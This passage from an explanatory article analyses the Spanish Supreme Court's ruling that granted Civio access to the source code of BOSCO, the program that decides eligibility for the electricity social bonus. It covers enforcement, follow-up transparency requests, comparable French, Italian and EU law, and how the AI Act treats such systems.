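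As a fallback, Civio asked for partial access. Article 16 of the Transparency Act requires a public body to release the rest of a document when a limit on access covers only part of it, unless the remainder would be misleading or meaningless. Civio cared most about the module that decides whether someone qualifies, and it had suggested that the government leave out the code that connects BOSCO to other databases. The lower courts refused to consider the request for partial access because Civio first made it in its closing submissions. Civio replied that a request for the whole code naturally includes a request for part of it.

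At the July hearing, Civio narrowed its fallback request for partial access to the part of the code that makes the decision. The State Attorney argued that copyright and security concerns applied to the entire program and that Civio hadn't shown which parts the ministry could safely release. The Supreme Court granted Civio's main request for the full code, so it didn't have to settle that dispute. Civio had expected the Court's first ruling on how partial access works, but that question remains open.

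### What the Court ordered

The Supreme Court annulled the Transparency Council's decision and both lower courts' judgments. It declared that Civio has the right to access BOSCO's source code and ordered the government to provide it. The stated purpose is to let Civio learn how the program decides on the bono social and check that it complies with the law.

The Court attached no conditions to the order. When discussing copyright, it mentioned precautions that could reduce the risk of misuse, such as a ban on distributing the code or using it for other purposes without permission, a warning about liability, a signed undertaking to limit its use, or a duty of confidentiality. It included none of them in the operative part of the ruling.

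The Court ordered the release of BOSCO's code, but its general doctrine does not require release in every case. The Court described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies, although it isn't one of the fundamental rights that the Spanish constitution specially protects. When public bodies use automated decisions, especially about social rights, they must give people the information they need to understand how the system works. This "may require, on occasion" access to the source code. A request for another program's code will therefore need a new balancing test that considers that program's purpose, owner and risks.

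Civio read the ruling more broadly and announced that it now applies to "any, any algorithm" that public bodies use and that affects citizens. That is a fair description of the duty to explain, but the Court didn't declare a general right to source code. Tahirí Moreno points out that the ruling directly affects only BOSCO, though its reasoning may influence later cases.

The Court also awarded no costs at any level, because there had been real doubt about the legal question. Civio therefore had to pay its own lawyers but no longer owed the State the €3,500 that the two lower courts had ordered.

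## What has the ruling changed in Spain and abroad?

According to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, the government had still not handed over BOSCO's source code at the end of 2025, more than three months after the Supreme Court ordered it to. Civio made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026 and also wanted the code's documentation. Civio's online timeline of the case has no entries for 2026, and the code isn't among the case files available for download there. The page may be out of date, so it is uncertain whether the government has handed over the code since the end of 2025.

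Under Spanish law, Civio can ask a court to enforce the judgment if the government hasn't complied two months after receiving it. The request would go to Central Administrative Court no. 8, which ruled against Civio in 2021, because the court that first heard a case enforces the final judgment. The court can then fine the responsible officials between €150 and €1,500, and repeat the fine until they comply.

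It also matters which version of the code the government delivers. Civio asked in 2018 for the version then in use, but the order refers to BOSCO's source code without specifying a version. The rules of the bono social have changed several times since 2018, and the ministry may have corrected some of the program's errors. The current code would show whether BOSCO follows today's rules, but programmers would need the older version to find out why it turned down the people who called Civio.

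### New requests and court cases

The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights litigation in Europe, has given Civio €25,000 to use the ruling against other public bodies. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) names algorithms in social security and public employment services as priority targets. Civio is to file requests that cite the judgment, record which bodies refuse and on what grounds, and pick two or three cases suitable for court. In August 2026, eleven months after the ruling, it was still preparing the requests.

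A dispute over one employment system had already reached Galicia's high court. Civio wants the model used in an AI system that the regional government, the Xunta, has for matching unemployed people with job offers. The Xunta and the regional transparency commission both oppose this in court. According to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026), they argue that publication would cost them their "return on investment", and they cite unspecified security problems.

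Under the Supreme Court's reasoning on BOSCO, an unspecified security risk is unlikely to justify withholding source code. The investment argument is less clear-cut, because the Court gave BOSCO's copyright little weight partly because the state wasn't selling the program. Disclosure could harm the Xunta's interests if it plans to license its system to other governments. But if it uses the system only in its own employment service, its spending is no more relevant than the ministry's spending on BOSCO.

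The Supreme Court has a second source code case, about a program that the Madrid region uses to draw the members of civil service examination panels by lot. The Transparency Council, which refused Civio the BOSCO code in 2019, is appealing against the refusal to release this program's code. The Court issued its order in the appeal on 10 September 2025, one day before the BOSCO ruling. The case was still pending in mid-2026, when the judge who drafted that ruling discussed it (Quintana Carretero, in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*). The lottery program does not decide anyone's right to a benefit, so the case could show how far the BOSCO reasoning extends beyond social rights. There is also a strong argument for letting people read the code, because the result of a single draw does not show whether it was fair.

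Ministries might resist Civio's new requests by claiming that their decision-making is confidential. The administration had used this argument to withhold information about a program that calculates pensions and another that supports the handling of sick leave and parental benefits. In 2023 the Transparency Council found that it had not justified doing so. Quintana Carretero, who also reviews these decisions, doubts that this limit on access can ever apply to a fully automated decision that only checks legal conditions, since there are no deliberations to protect.

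In the same year, the Council accepted a refusal to release the questionnaire for VioGén, a system for assessing the danger to victims of gender violence, and the protocol for using it. The applicant had not asked for the code. The administration argued that disclosing the system's parameters could undermine the protection of victims, and the Council agreed that caution should prevail. That danger is specific to VioGén, unlike the general warnings about BOSCO, and the BOSCO ruling does not rule out such a refusal.

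In a report on access to source code, Madrid's city council calls the ruling especially relevant to the handling of transparency requests, on which authorities had previously taken different positions (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025).

### Registers of public algorithms

People can request a program's code only if they know the program exists, so Civio is campaigning with a coalition called AI Citizen for a mandatory national register of algorithms and automated systems. The coalition believes outsiders should be able to trace and audit any automated system that affects decisions about rights, public money or oversight. Civio had written to the government in 2022, long before the ruling, about how algorithms should be supervised in future.

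The Basque government already has a register, which it presents as a tool of democratic control. El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco usan Microsoft* (2026) reports that eight of the 17 listed systems use Microsoft or OpenAI technology and that none of the 17 has evidence of an audit. One system profiles jobseekers, and another groups applicants for subsidised housing by age, sex and income, without measures against discrimination. The register omits the systems that the Basque police use to score risks and analyse recordings, so readers may assume that those systems don't exist.

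National law is vaguer. Under a 2022 equality law, public bodies must "favour" mechanisms that address bias, transparency and accountability in their decision-making algorithms, where technically feasible. They must also prioritise transparency in how they design and use these algorithms. Neither requirement creates a register or gives an applicant a deadline to enforce. Galicia passed its own law on artificial intelligence in April 2025. Both laws predate the BOSCO ruling, so neither resulted from it.

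Civio considers reform of the Transparency Act urgent and fears that the government's draft open government bill will delay it by putting so much into a single law. Civio also wants consequences for non-compliance, and its own wait for BOSCO's code is a good reason to introduce them.

### Jurists on code and regulations

Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law, thinks the Supreme Court could have gone further and treated BOSCO as a regulation. According to Quintana Carretero's summary, Ponce Solé argues that the program translates an existing rule into code so that the state can apply it automatically to countless future cases. He limits this claim to public algorithms that develop a law by translating it for machines.

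If BOSCO's code counted as a regulation, the Spanish state would have had to publish it in 2017 without waiting for a request, because regulations must be published before they can take effect. Copyright would not have been an obstacle either. But the government would have to treat changes to the code as changes to the law, and it isn't obvious that fixing a programming error should need a legislative procedure. A duty to publish the code of benefit programs could achieve most of the same transparency without that complication.

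In *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, written for El Derecho, Susana de la Sierra classified BOSCO's output as something like a preliminary administrative act that determines a private one. The program decides whether a customer qualifies, and the electricity company then applies or refuses the discount. This explains why refused applicants complain under consumer law instead of suing the ministry. It also explains why Civio's case was so unusual, since the Supreme Court was reviewing access to the program rather than a household's refusal.

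Quintana Carretero, writing in his own name, stresses the limits of the Court's decision. He says access to source code is neither the only nor the best way to meet the demand for transparency. He notes that most citizens can't read code and that a duty to publish it could deter qualified suppliers from working for the state. For software that a public body buys, he thinks it will generally be enough to disclose that the system exists, what data it uses, how it works and the reasons for its decisions. A confidentiality clause in the contract limits access, although the balancing test still applies.

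His first objection is weak. Most citizens wouldn't get much from reading a public contract either, but they benefit when journalists read it for them. The objection about suppliers is more serious, but the solution creates a risk that a ministry could make its software harder to examine by buying it under a confidentiality clause. That risk depends largely on how strictly courts apply the balancing test to such contracts.

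Quintana Carretero also says that public bodies' systems should explain their decisions, and that independent experts should be able to verify that the systems apply the law correctly. Quintana Carretero warns that bodies that don't ensure this "expose themselves" to disclosure of all their documentation, including the source code if necessary. In this view, access to code is a remedy for missing explanations and audits. That is narrower than Civio's reading of the ruling, but it gives ministries a reason to provide both.

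Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, says the ruling consolidates algorithmic transparency, especially in matters of social rights and vulnerable people. Tahirí Moreno reads the ruling more narrowly, as directly affecting only BOSCO, which is correct about the order itself. The two views are compatible, because a ruling on one program can still guide lower courts when they weigh later requests.

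### France, Italy and the EU Court of Justice

France settled by statute whether source code counts as an administrative document, a question Civio had to litigate in Spain. In 2015 the French commission on access to administrative documents held that the source code of the tax authority's income tax simulator was such a document. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 then added source code to the legal definition. Anyone can request it, but the state can refuse if release would endanger public security or the security of its information systems. Under French law, Civio would therefore have had a clearer right to request BOSCO's code, but it might still have had to contest security objections.

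French law also requires explanations of individual decisions. An administration that uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone must say so in the decision, and since July 2020 a fully automated decision that doesn't say so has been void. On request, the administration must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to that person. BOSCO's refusals reach the retailer without reasons, which falls well short of this standard.

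Italy's rules come from its judges. In 2019 the Council of State heard cases from teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to posts far from home, sometimes while lower-ranked colleagues got posts nearby. In judgment 2270/2019, the court held that a rule keeps its full legal force when the state expresses it in mathematical form. It said citizens must be able to know the rule and judges to review it, including who wrote the algorithm, how it reaches a decision and what data it uses.

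In Judgment 8472/2019, the court added that a significant decision should not depend on an algorithm alone and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also rejected the suppliers' claim to confidentiality because a company that lets its software be used to exercise public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of Quintana Carretero's position on confidentiality clauses, and it is closer than the BOSCO ruling to Civio's original argument that the code is the rule.

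The EU Court of Justice dealt with a different right in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result. The GDPR gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court had to decide what that means.

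The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't rule out access in advance for every case that involves a trade secret.

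Since Spain's data protection agency has classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions, the same right should apply to its applicants. A widow could ask which conditions BOSCO had checked and what income it had used. If the answer included only the pension test, she would see that BOSCO hadn't compared her income with the limit. She could learn this without the code, but only about her own case. Civio's right to the code lets it look for errors that affect people who never complain.

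The BOSCO ruling has attracted attention outside Spain. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) accompanied a full English translation. The clearest response from abroad is praise. OBSERVACOM's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* calls the ruling a milestone and reports that the state can't invoke intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny. That overstates the holding, since copyright can still limit access, subject to the balancing test.

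Vink writes that courts and campaigners elsewhere in Europe are watching how Spain applies the right, but neither text names a foreign judgment or law that relies on the BOSCO ruling. The Supreme Court was interpreting Spain's Transparency Act, so a foreign court could use the ruling only as a persuasive example. So far, it is easier to trace foreign influence on the BOSCO case, since Civio relied on the Italian case law and the Supreme Court on a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights.

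### Source code and trained models

A programmer with the source code can check BOSCO's rules against the decree line by line. To build a trained model, by contrast, developers write code that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers on example data. The finished program uses those weights to classify new cases. Two models can run on identical code and classify the same person differently because they were trained on different examples.

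Someone who wanted to check the Xunta's job-matching system would therefore need more than its source code. With the weights, they could run the model on invented jobseekers and see what it recommends. The training data could show whether the past placements it learned from had disadvantaged women or older workers. Test results for each group would show how often it makes mistakes about people in that group. The skin-cancer system that Civio investigated had learned almost exclusively from images of white people, which reading its code would not reveal.

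Disclosing a simple model can still reveal a lot about how it works. In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions of a risk score that France's family benefits agency used to select households for checks. The files included the weight of each factor, so the group could show that low income and unemployment raised a household's score. A large neural network has far too many weights to read this way.

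Quintana Carretero acknowledges that even with the source code, it is hard to explain why a deep learning system reached a particular decision. He concludes that the BOSCO doctrine matters more for such systems, and that public bodies may not use "black box" AI to decide on citizens' rights without an effective way to explain the results. But the doctrine mentions only source code, so future applicants will have to persuade courts to extend it to weights, training data and tests.

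The Transparency Act's broad definition of public information gives them a good starting point. A weights file on the Xunta's servers should qualify. Training data is harder to release because it may contain people's employment histories. The Act is also less useful when a government rents a model from a company, as may be the case for some of the eight Basque systems that use Microsoft or OpenAI technology. A government can't release weights it never receives, but it could still release its instructions to the model, its contract and any test results.

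### The EU AI Act and Spain's supervisor

BOSCO is probably not AI under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people. The preamble also recognises AI that reasons from encoded knowledge, but comparing a household's income with a limit set by decree involves no inference of that kind. Ponce Solé disagrees and calls BOSCO an AI system.

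If a ministry replaced BOSCO with a trained model, the Act would normally classify the new system as high-risk because a public authority would be using it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The developer would have to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The ministry would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system, register its use in an EU database, and explain the system's role to people affected by a decision. The Act doesn't require either of them to publish the source code.

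These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a Spaniard whose benefit depends on a trained model must rely mainly on the GDPR and the Transparency Act. Those whose benefit depends on a program like BOSCO will still have to rely mainly on these two laws after that date.

The same distinction affects the Supreme Court's remark that Spain had no independent authority to check automated decision programs. Spain had created an AI supervision agency, AESIA, before the ruling. Quintana Carretero points to a 2023 decree that allows AESIA to examine AI systems in public administration on its own initiative. The agency can also issue binding reports on whether a public body may start or continue using such a system, and give technical advice to judges who ask for it. He suggests that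 AESIA could carry out the checks the Court found missing.

The Court's remark was therefore too broad as applied to trained AI, at least on paper. It remains accurate for BOSCO unless AESIA interprets "artificial intelligence" more widely than the AI Act does. AESIA's independence is also questionable, because it is attached to the digital transformation ministry and would supervise other parts of the same government. AESIA could stop a faulty system with a binding report, which Civio can't do, but Civio can choose what to investigate and publish its findings without answering to a minister.
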